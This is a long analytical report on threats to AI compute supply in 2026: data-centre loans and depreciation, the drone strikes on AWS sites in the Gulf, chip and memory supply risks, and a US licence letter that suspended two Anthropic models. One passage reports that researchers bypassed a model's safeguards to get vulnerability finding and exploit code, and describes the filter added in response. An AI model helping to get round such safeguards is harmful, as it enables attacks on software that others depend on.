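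Late delivery can also allow a customer to leave a contract. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion deal with Nscale if a major project in West Virginia is late. In August Nscale had about 25,000 of its nearly 500,000 planned advanced chips online. A late transformer could therefore lead Nscale to lose a customer and, as a result, a loan. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a mix of loans, insurance policies and payments tied to milestones, in which one missed step can expose backers and insurers to losses.

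A delay costs money even if no one withdraws. Interest keeps building up, and in a six-month delay the site in the example would also miss $165 million of income. A delay like the one at CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, postpones income from customers but not necessarily payments to lenders. CoreWeave is due to start repaying its August loan in February 2027.

### When chips lose value faster than the loan shrinks

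If the customer stops paying, the lenders' remaining protection is the resale value of the chips. Suppose the $1 billion loan at 7% covered 70% of the chips' cost, so they cost about $1.43 billion new. The two rates of decline in resale value below are invented, since nobody knows the real one.

| End of year | Loan still owed ($ million) | Chips' value, falling 25% a year ($ million) | Chips' value, falling 35% a year ($ million) |
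|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 826 | 1,071 | 929 |
| 2 | 640 | 804 | 604 |
| 3 | 441 | 603 | 392 |
| 4 | 228 | 452 | 255 |
| 5 | 0 | 339 | 166 |

If the chips lose 25% of their value a year, the lenders can always recover their money by selling them. If they lose 35% a year, they are worth less than the debt at the end of the second and third years, despite the 30% the owner put in at the start. A default in those years would cost the lenders money. Default is also more likely if chips have become cheap, because rents would have fallen too.

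The Bank of England finds the evidence on chip depreciation mixed. Shortages and continuing demand for older models suggest chips stay useful longer, while rapid innovation could shorten their lives. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its equipment over six years in its accounts. Its lenders are more cautious, and Cape Fear Advisors finds that the loans CoreWeave guarantees must be repaid in about four and a half years. SpaceX has to repay the cost of each batch of leased chips in 4.75 years.

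### When a loan outlasts the contract behind it

Many borrowers count on finding new money or new customers partway through a loan. CoreWeave's August loan of $2.6 billion lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average three. Earlier loans of this kind were backed by contracts that lasted until the debt matured, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). CoreWeave (2026) presents the change as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for chips, but it also leaves lenders more exposed. In the example at 7%, the borrower still owes $441 million after three years and would have to earn it from customers who have not yet signed contracts.

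CoreWeave has a longer gap between its leases and its customers' contracts. It leases data centres for 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter terms, according to the New York Times, as cited by Parekh. Some investors compare the company to WeWork, which took long leases on offices and rented out desks by the month. CoreWeave rejects the comparison, and its customers' contracts run for years rather than months. But if rents fell sharply in 2030, it would still owe its landlords the old amounts into the 2040s.

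Short loans carry the most immediate risk, because the borrower has to replace them soon, whatever the market is like. Core Scientific, which owns data centres and rents space to CoreWeave, has borrowed $925 million for 364 days. The interest starts at 3.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight lending in dollars, and rises in three steps to 4.75 points the longer the loan goes unpaid. Core Scientific can draw another $200 million only if the stock market values it at $3 billion or more, so it could lose access to that money in a slump, when it would be most likely to need it.

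### The fall in borrowing in September 2026

Companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in June 2026 and $23 billion in September, a drop of 80%. Many articles repeated these figures in October. *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) cites the Financial Times for them, but they appear to come from a Morgan Stanley report. *AI Bond Issuance Suddenly Hits the Brakes in September* (Gao), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises that report in detail.

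Morgan Stanley called the fall a pause rather than a retreat. It gave three causes:

- The large technology companies had done much of the year's borrowing by the end of the summer. AI-related issuance had reached $466 billion by the end of September, more than twice the total for all of 2025.
- New sites were having trouble with permits, power and local politics, so fewer projects were ready to borrow.
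- Interest rates had risen quickly, and some projects had to renegotiate their terms.

Comparing June with September also exaggerates the change, because June was the peak of the year. September was 56% below the average for the first nine months, which was about $52 billion a month. But AI companies issued no bonds in the US investment-grade market in September.

Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to recover in the last quarter. It earns fees from arranging such deals, so it has an interest in predicting a recovery, but later figures support the forecast. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the total at $599 billion in late November. If that figure counts the same kinds of debt as the earlier total, companies issued $133 billion in about two months, which is faster than the average earlier in the year. The comparison is rough because definitions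 vary, and a separate Federal Reserve measure in the same article exceeds $680 billion.

The recovery did not reach everyone. Mills reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed the bank was tightening credit. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, cites a manager at a large European bank who said the bank was close to its limit on lending to technology, media and telecoms companies. A bank near its limit may turn down a sound project simply because it has already lent to several similar ones.

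### What CoreWeave pays to borrow

CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September and interest costs of $846 million for the quarter, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The interest was four times the company's operating income of $207 million. This comparison overstates the strain, because operating income already subtracts depreciation, which uses no cash. But CoreWeave also has to repay the loans, and it plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings this year.

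The rates it pays vary widely. Except in the last row, these are the effective rates that Cape Fear Advisors takes from CoreWeave's quarterly report:

| CoreWeave's borrowing | What the lenders rely on | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loan of March 2026 | Meta's contract and the equipment serving it | 7% |
| Loan of May 2026 | Equipment, contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee | 9% |
| Loan of August 2026 | The same, with shorter contracts | 11% |
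| Loan of July 2023 | Equipment, contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee | 15% |
| Unsecured bonds | CoreWeave's own promise to pay | 9% to 10% |
| One unsecured bond, at its October market price | CoreWeave's own promise to pay | Above 15% |

CoreWeave was a young company when it took out the 2023 loan, and lending against AI chips was new, so the 15% on that loan is not a sign of recent trouble. The rise from 7% in March to 11% in August is hard to interpret because each loan had weaker backing than the one before it.

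The bond in the last row is better evidence of the autumn tightening. A bond pays fixed interest, so its yield rises when its price falls. In October investors sold CoreWeave's bonds and shares for several days, and the yield on one bond passed 15%. That price implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations, according to the New York Times report that Parekh relays. Such estimates tend to run high because part of a risky bond's yield compensates investors for the risk.

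By November CoreWeave had stopped using unsecured debt, its most expensive kind, and its finance chief said the parent company did not plan to issue more through 2027 at current yields. Instead, it expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and a new loan tied to customer contracts. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5% on that loan, about half the yield on its unsecured bonds and close to the cost of the Meta loan in March.

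If CoreWeave gets that rate, investors will have become much more wary of the company, but not much more wary of its best customers. CoreWeave could keep building for a customer like Meta but would find it harder to add capacity for start-ups or for customers it hasn't found yet. A small AI developer could therefore lose access to compute even while the industry keeps growing.

### Oracle's loans for Project Jupiter

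When banks make a very large loan, they usually plan to sell most of it to other investors, a process called syndication. Banks lent about $18 billion for Project Jupiter. In September they were quoting those loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to the Taiwanese news service SunMedia, and banks including Santander and Jefferies were struggling to find buyers. Construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and uncertainty about the site's power supply worried investors. The rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, in July.

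At 90 cents on the dollar, selling the whole $18 billion would cost the banks $1.8 billion. The discount doesn't take money away from Jupiter, as long as the banks have committed to lend it. It is more likely to affect the next project, because banks that are stuck with old loans have less room for new ones and will want better terms. An investor who can buy an existing five-year loan at 90 cents earns roughly 2.5 percentage points more a year than the loan's stated rate, and has little reason to accept a lower return from a new borrower with similar problems.

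Oracle could still raise money itself. On 2 November it announced plans to raise $20 billion by issuing shares and bonds. The air permit and the pipeline are therefore more immediate risks to Jupiter than a shortage of cash, though a further downgrade would take Oracle out of investment grade and make its borrowing more expensive.

### Projects that lost a backer

A project that loses one source of money can survive if its customer is strong enough. In December 2025 the investment firm Blue Owl declined to fund a $10 billion data centre for Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan. Oracle said that the developer, Related Digital, had chosen another equity partner and that the deal was still on schedule. The developer had a signed tenant, and other investors were willing to consider the project.

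Fermi, which is planning a very large campus in Texas called Project Matador, has had a harder time. In the same month, a prospective tenant cancelled an agreement to contribute $150 million to construction. A year later, the only tenant document Cape Fear Advisors could find was a non-binding letter of intent. Fermi has still borrowed for turbines and other equipment, but at effective rates of 12.3% to 16.9%.

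In Indonesia, ZanKore obtained a $3.1 billion loan from banks in September, but the banks missed their October target for selling it on. NVIDIA has offered a contract covering capacity that ZanKore can't sell, but the two companies have not finalized the terms. Since November, most chips bound for Indonesia have also needed a US licence, which gives investors another reason to wait.

The largest doubt concerns SB Energy, from which OpenAI has leased its 10-gigawatt campus. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reports that SB Energy has not completed a single data centre and needs $174 billion of capital. Its plan to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $50 billion is on hold. It has contracts worth $430 billion in future revenue, but most of that is to come from OpenAI, so its lenders would be relying on a customer that has been having trouble raising money itself. According to Ma,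 OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion.

### Is there really a shortage of money?

The largest companies have had little difficulty raising money. Within about a week in the autumn, SpaceX said it had closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Bank of America analysts said capital remained ample for investment-grade companies and for projects with guarantees from suppliers. Morgan Stanley thinks higher interest rates have little effect on the strongest hyperscalers, because they expect high returns on AI and still have modest debts.

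Despite the sums involved, these companies have some concerns about financing. Meta said it would be prudent to raise money before other companies took what was available, and S&P changed the outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative. Neoclouds are under much more pressure. The chief executive of Nebius says it has raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 gigawatts of capacity, and Firmus, another neocloud, shelved a share sale that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. Overall, lenders and investors seem more likely to have become selective than to have run out of money.

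Chip suppliers have helped to finance projects when banks hesitate to lend. *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August NVIDIA brought Apollo, BlackRock and KKR into a $500 billion effort to finance AI infrastructure. This can save a good project that banks can't take on because of their lending limits. It also makes NVIDIA's income depend partly on customers that can pay only because NVIDIA helped them borrow.

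### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread. According to Dow Jones Newswires' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, and that their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion.

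An off-balance-sheet commitment is often a lease or guarantee. A separate company borrows the money and builds the data centre, and a hyperscaler promises to rent it or to cover some of the losses. The lenders are relying on the hyperscaler, but the debt belongs to the separate company, so an outsider who adds up the hyperscaler's own loans will miss it.

Circular financing is dangerous because a lender's protections can fail together. Suppose a chip supplier invests in a neocloud, which uses the money to buy the supplier's chips, and the supplier also guarantees some of the neocloud's income. If demand for AI disappoints, the neocloud's customers pay less, its chips lose resale value and the supplier's guarantee becomes weaker at the same time, so these don't give a lender three separate protections.

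The Bank found that spillovers from the autumn's market swings had been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient, and it did not predict a crash. In July it had examined a much worse case, in which US share prices fell by 45% and the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rose by 3.5 percentage points. Adding 3.5 points to the 7% interest rate on the loan in the earlier example raises the yearly repayment from $244 million to $267 million and lowers the coverage ratio from 1.35 to 1.24. A lender that requires 1.35 would refuse a project it would have accepted before, even if its customers' plans had not changed.

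### Unbuilt capacity and finished capacity

If money runs out before a data centre is finished, its compute arrives late or never. A half-built site can't earn anything, and a new owner has to spend more before it can. Morgan Stanley finds that the extra yield investors demand on secured data-centre bonds varies mainly with construction risks, such as late permits, power and doubtful leases, and that these risks affect bonds backed by operating sites much less.

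A finished data centre is usually worth running even if its owner is bankrupt. The 15% borrower in the example can't meet its repayments after its income falls, but the site still earns $280.5 million a year more than it costs to run. If a buyer borrows the full purchase price of $800 million at 15% for five years, the repayments are about $239 million a year and the coverage ratio is 1.18. The original owner and perhaps its lenders lose money, but the chips keep running. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Most of their chips could well be running under other owners by then, except those too old to be worth the electricity.

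Customers may lose their compute even if the chips keep running. A US company in bankruptcy can ask the court for permission to drop contracts that lose it money. If an AI developer had rented chips cheaply and rents had since risen, a new owner would have good reason to end the contract and rent the chips to someone else.

Lenders often prefer to leave the borrower in charge after a default. In 2024 CoreWeave broke several terms of a $7.6 billion loan led by the investment firm Blackstone and secured on AI chips. This was legally a default, although CoreWeave had not missed a payment. The lenders waived the breaches and amended the loan, and no one lost access to compute.

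Some Bitcoin mining companies really could not pay their debts. Miners also fill data centres with specialised chips and often borrow against them, and many got into difficulty when the price of Bitcoin fell in 2022. Core Scientific, the company with the 364-day loan, went into bankruptcy that December, kept mining throughout, and emerged in January 2024. It then began converting sites for CoreWeave's AI chips.

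Iris Energy, which now rents out AI chips under the name IREN, took the opposite course. In November 2022 it unplugged Bitcoin machines that secured about $108 million of loans to two of its subsidiaries. The machines were earning roughly $2 million a month after running costs, but the subsidiaries owed about $7 million a month, and the lender could not claim the parent company's other assets. Iris kept its buildings and power connections and later filled the space with other machines. Lenders have more reason to keep AI chips running, because the chips are easier to rent to a new customer than Bitcoin machines, which can do only one job. But if the borrower controls the building and the lender has a claim only on the chips, a dispute could still leave working chips without power.

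## How do wars, suppliers and contracts cut off compute?

Chips usually keep running after their owner goes bankrupt because someone else wants the income, but an attack can disable the chips themselves. On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre failures, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

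### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

Amazon initially said that "objects" had struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power and the generators, The Stack reported. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) noted that the company first confirmed late on 2 March that drones were responsible. Drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE, and another had come down near the site in Bahrain. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Amazon's list of the effects: structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires.

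Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target, a claim Amazon declined to comment on. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, found no public evidence on whether the strikes affected any of it.

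Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Iran's state media later claimed cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain data centre. Amazon has confirmed that the damage in Bahrain spread to several sites and that it cannot restore the data there. This is consistent with the Iranian claim, but several smaller hits could have had the same result.

### Why the backup sites failed together

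AWS groups its data centres into regions, and each region has at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can pass between them quickly. They are usually far enough apart that a fire, flood or power cut affects only one, but an attacker with long-range drones can reach them all.

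The attack took two of the three zones in the UAE region offline. If each zone normally ran at 60% of its capacity, two zones could carry the whole region's load at 90% each, but a single zone would have to run at 180%. Real services are even harder to move because some data and software exist in only one zone. TahawulTech reported that customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region on 2 March, although machines already running in the third zone were supposed to be unaffected.

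The odds of such a failure depend on whether the zones fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year, the chance that at least two of the three have one in the same year is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Adding a 1% yearly chance of a war that disables two zones at once raises the total chance to about 1.03%, roughly 34 times as high. A fourth zone nearby would help little, because the same war could reach it.

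TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers need a copy in another region to be protected against a regional disaster, and that they have to arrange it themselves. Many had relied on other zones in the same region. The ride-hailing company Careem, two payments firms and several of the UAE's largest banks reported disruptions.

### How long recovery took

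| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Two of three zones offline, connection faults in the third | One zone offline |
| 1 April | Two zones still badly impaired | Service impaired |
| During April | Two zones still badly impaired | Second zone disrupted, whole region offline |
| 30 April | Amazon expects recovery to take several months | Offline |
| 15 September | Data in one zone lost, work continuing on the other two | All data held only in the region lost |

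Early reports about recovery in the UAE were too hopeful. On 3 March Amazon said that recovery was making progress. Four weeks later the database company MongoDB was urging customers to move out rather than wait, in its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). At the end of April Amazon still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Amazon had also suspended billing there, Tom's Hardware reported.

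On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover anything held only in its Bahrain region or in one of the UAE zones. It attributed the loss in Bahrain to damage beyond what its backup design could withstand (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept working in March, still needed repair.

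According to the UAE notice that StatusGator copied from Amazon's dashboard, Amazon has given up on the old data and machines in one zone but is replacing damaged infrastructure. Amazon promised more news on Bahrain in early 2027. Some headlines went further and implied that the sites would never reopen, including Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

Most customers had moved to other regions by then. A bank may be unable to move if its regulator requires it to keep data in the country, and a company that needs AI chips has to find available ones elsewhere. Amazon has not published how many AI chips it lost and seldom discloses even how many data centres it has, so nobody outside the company can say how much the strikes reduced the supply of AI compute. The two regions matter here mainly as evidence of what could happen to a much larger AI site.

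### What the strikes did to the Gulf's AI campuses

The largest such site is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42. The original plan was for 5 gigawatts on 26 square kilometres. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is close to an air base that hosts US troops and that Iran had already attacked.

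The UAE now seems likely to spread most of the campus across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup cooling, and data centres underground or inside mountains. The first phase, whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, is expected to continue with some added protection. These details come from unnamed sources, and G42 says only that work is going as planned and that it keeps the specifics under review.

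Splitting a 5-gigawatt campus into ten equal sites would limit the damage from any one strike. A hit on a substation that could shut down the whole campus would instead remove 10% of its capacity. But ten sites need ten sets of power lines, guards and air defences, and slow links between them make it harder to train one large model across them. Hardening the buildings gives limited protection because the cooling units and generators are usually outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

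Securing customers may be a bigger problem than construction. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, or 1 gigawatt, but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. The war may not be the reason for the delay. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain says its plan for more than 6 gigawatts is still on schedule, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). So far, the strikes have had a clearer effect on the design of the Gulf's AI campuses than on their size.

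An undamaged site can also lose its connection to users. Seventeen submarine cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Kahn notes that the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were in active conflict zones in March. A training run can continue without much outside traffic, but a site needs a working connection to answer questions from users in Europe.

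### Taiwan, South Korea and the materials they import

A war can also interrupt compute at sites far from the fighting if it stops the supply of new chips. Taiwan makes and packages about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

Chip factories in turn depend on imports. They use helium to cool wafers and keep equipment clean, and Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's supply as a by-product of natural gas. Qatar ships its helium through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed in March. QatarEnergy also stopped production at its main gas complex that month after Iranian attacks. Factories can't store liquid helium for years because it slowly boils away even in insulated containers. They can recycle much of what they use and buy helium from the United States at a higher price.

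Natural gas also links the Gulf to AI chips. Taiwan generates almost half of its electricity from gas and imports nearly all of that gas. Before the war, it bought about a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar. Its storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply, so it has to replace lost cargoes quickly, usually by outbidding other buyers. Neither shortage is known to have halted Taiwan's leading chip factories.

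China controls several other materials. It refines almost all of the world's gallium, which is used in power electronics and communications chips. It has required export licences for gallium since 2023. In October 2025 it also announced, and soon paused, rare-earth controls that would have required case-by-case approval for use in advanced logic and memory chips. Chip factories use small quantities of these materials and can hold stocks, so a short ban might do little. A long ban would be harder to manage because new refineries take years to build.

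### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory became scarce in 2026 without a war or a ban, because AI companies wanted more than the three big producers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) could make. High-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage of ordinary memory. Micron says that it needs about three times as much silicon wafer for the same number of bits. If a factory moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind, then:

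ordinary memory lost = 10% of the original bits

high-bandwidth memory gained = 10% ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3% of the original bits

The factory's total output falls by 6.7% while demand is growing.

In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold all its 2026 memory output. Two months later Micron told investors it could supply several important customers with only half to two-thirds of what they wanted. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise 90% to 95% in one quarter.

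Even such large price rises have little effect on the cost of an AI server. An eight-chip server might contain 2 terabytes of ordinary memory in 32 modules of 64 gigabytes. Counterpoint Research put the price of such a module at $255 in the third quarter of 2025 and expected $700 by March 2026:

32 × ($700 − $255) ≈ $14,200

That is less than 4% of the price of a $400,000 server. An AI company can easily afford this, so the shortage hits makers of phones and cheap computers first. An AI developer faces a greater danger if the memory doesn't arrive at all, because the server can't run without it. Producers sell most of their output under long agreements, which favours hyperscalers over a neocloud that orders late. New factories will help only slowly. Micron's next American plant, in Idaho, is due to start producing wafers in mid-2027.

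### A scenario: Taiwan stops for a year

A blockade or war could stop all chip exports from Taiwan. This scenario uses invented round numbers and is not a forecast. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and, without the disruption, would add 100 more at a steady rate over the next year. Chips that have already left Taiwan keep deliveries normal for three months. Supply then falls to 10% of normal, roughly the share of advanced packaging done outside Taiwan.

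| | Units after one year |
|---|---|
| Existing compute | 100 |
| Three months of normal deliveries | 25 |
| Nine months at 10% | 7.5 |
| Total with the stoppage | 132.5 |
| Total without it | 200 |

Chips already running need nothing from Taiwan except spare parts. After a year, the world would have about a third more compute than when the stoppage began, but about a third less than planned. If the stoppage lasted a second year and compute would otherwise have doubled again, the total would have grown from 100 units to about 152 instead of 400.

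The 10% may be too high. TSMC makes some advanced processors in Arizona, but in late 2025 it still had to send NVIDIA's to Taiwan for packaging. Companies in other countries would try to expand, but they could not build new factories in time. Operators would keep old chips running longer than planned, though. A short interruption is far less serious. An earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC about $160 million, mostly in ruined wafers, and the company still met its revenue forecast for the quarter.

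### When a provider suspends a customer

A cloud customer can lose access even if the provider's machines are working. Standard contracts generally let the provider suspend an account immediately if it believes that serving the customer would break the law or its terms.

Microsoft used this power against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 22 July 2025. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara four days earlier because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Staff lost access to their email and to Teams, Microsoft's meeting software. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor US law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July. The refinery kept working, and the dispute was about office software, not AI. But a company that rents AI chips usually accepts similar terms, and eight days without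 the chips could stop its product.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry under its own terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out soon after the first report. Nayara had neither another provider nor a few weeks' warning, which together can let a customer keep most of what it has.

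### Cancelled leases and a dropped expansion

Tenants can also withdraw from data-centre projects. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US data-centre leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two landlords. A month later they said the company had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. Much of this capacity was not yet under a binding lease, which made it cheaper to drop. The analysts linked the decision to Microsoft's choice not to support more of OpenAI's training work.

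The same analysts found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the cancelled capacity, though many people read the cancellations as a sign that demand for AI was weakening. By that autumn Microsoft was short of compute itself, and in September 2025 it agreed to rent chips from Nebius for $17.4 billion.

At OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe builds the data centres, Oracle leases them and OpenAI uses them. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the site from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. OpenAI said it had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Oracle objected to the coverage and said the existing campus was on schedule, but the report was about the expansion. Later that month Crusoe announced 900 megawatts at Abilene for Microsoft, so the extra capacity at the site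 went to a different customer. If OpenAI builds as much elsewhere, its capacity will only be delayed.

### The licence letter on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two AI models without restricting any chips. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending their software against attack.

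On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any foreign person, anywhere, to have access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department had used the same kind of letter to stop NVIDIA's chip sales to China. Such letters usually concern particular buyers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

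The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. So it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available on the same service, and the chips could run those instead, so the world's compute did not change. But businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch models in the middle of their work.

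Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

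Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they do not show whether someone could have found a more dangerous one. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques.

Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed restricted.
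- On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, 19 days after switching it off. Mythos 5 was available again to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit its other partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic restored the service with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

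The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Mayer Brown says the letter conflicts with official opinions that had long kept cloud services outside the export rules, and that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if the Commerce Department already had this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

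*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the US government can withdraw a hosted model at any time, without notice and usually without compensation for the customer. Better identity checks would let Anthropic keep serving Americans during another such order, but they would not help users abroad. A government might also find it easier to issue an order that did not cut off Americans.

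Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and also keep the means to run open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and use. Open-weight models protect against a letter to Anthropic, but they may be weaker. In July 2026 British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, took full control of the target program in none of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. A company also needs its own chips to run such a model, and in Malaysia or Brazil it now needs a US licence to buy the most advanced ones.

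## How much planned capacity is really late?

Permits, transformers and loans have each delayed particular data centres, but these cases are poor evidence of how common delays are. In spring 2026, many news sites reported that half of the US data centres planned for that year were delayed or cancelled. The figure came from the research firm Sightline Climate, whose forecast covered the whole world and predicted delays rather than cancellations.

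### Sightline's forecast

Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, counted 777 data centres larger than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, totalling 190 gigawatts. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. When Sightline published the forecast on 24 February, only about 5 gigawatts of this was under construction. The other 11 gigawatts showed no visible progress, although a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang wrote that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 came late.

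Part of the evidence for this came from 2025, when 26% of expected capacity was delayed, according to Wang's article and a press release from Sightline Climate (2026). But Latitude Media, which interviewed Wang, reported that 26% of 110 projects, or about 29, were late, and Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) also gives the figure as a share of projects. The share of projects and the share of capacity would match only by coincidence, so somebody has probably confused the two. Wang expected 2026 to be worse because developers had planned the 2025 projects before labour and equipment became so scarce.

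If 30% to 50% of the capacity came late, the amount opening on time would be:

16 GW × (50% to 70%) = 8 to 11.2 GW

Even 8 gigawatts would exceed the nearly 6 that Axios gives for 2025, so Sightline was forecasting a record year. The forecast is harder to reconcile with Sightline's own count of construction, which had 5 gigawatts under way in February. At least 3 more would have had to go from no visible work to opening in about ten months. A few sites are built that fast, but it seems more likely that Sightline's count was too low.

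### How "delayed" became "cancelled"

The wording began to shift on the day the forecast came out. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, wrote that about a third of the year's data centres would be late "or may never be built at all". Wang had given Hiar some grounds for this, saying that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project won't be built. But Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations at the time.

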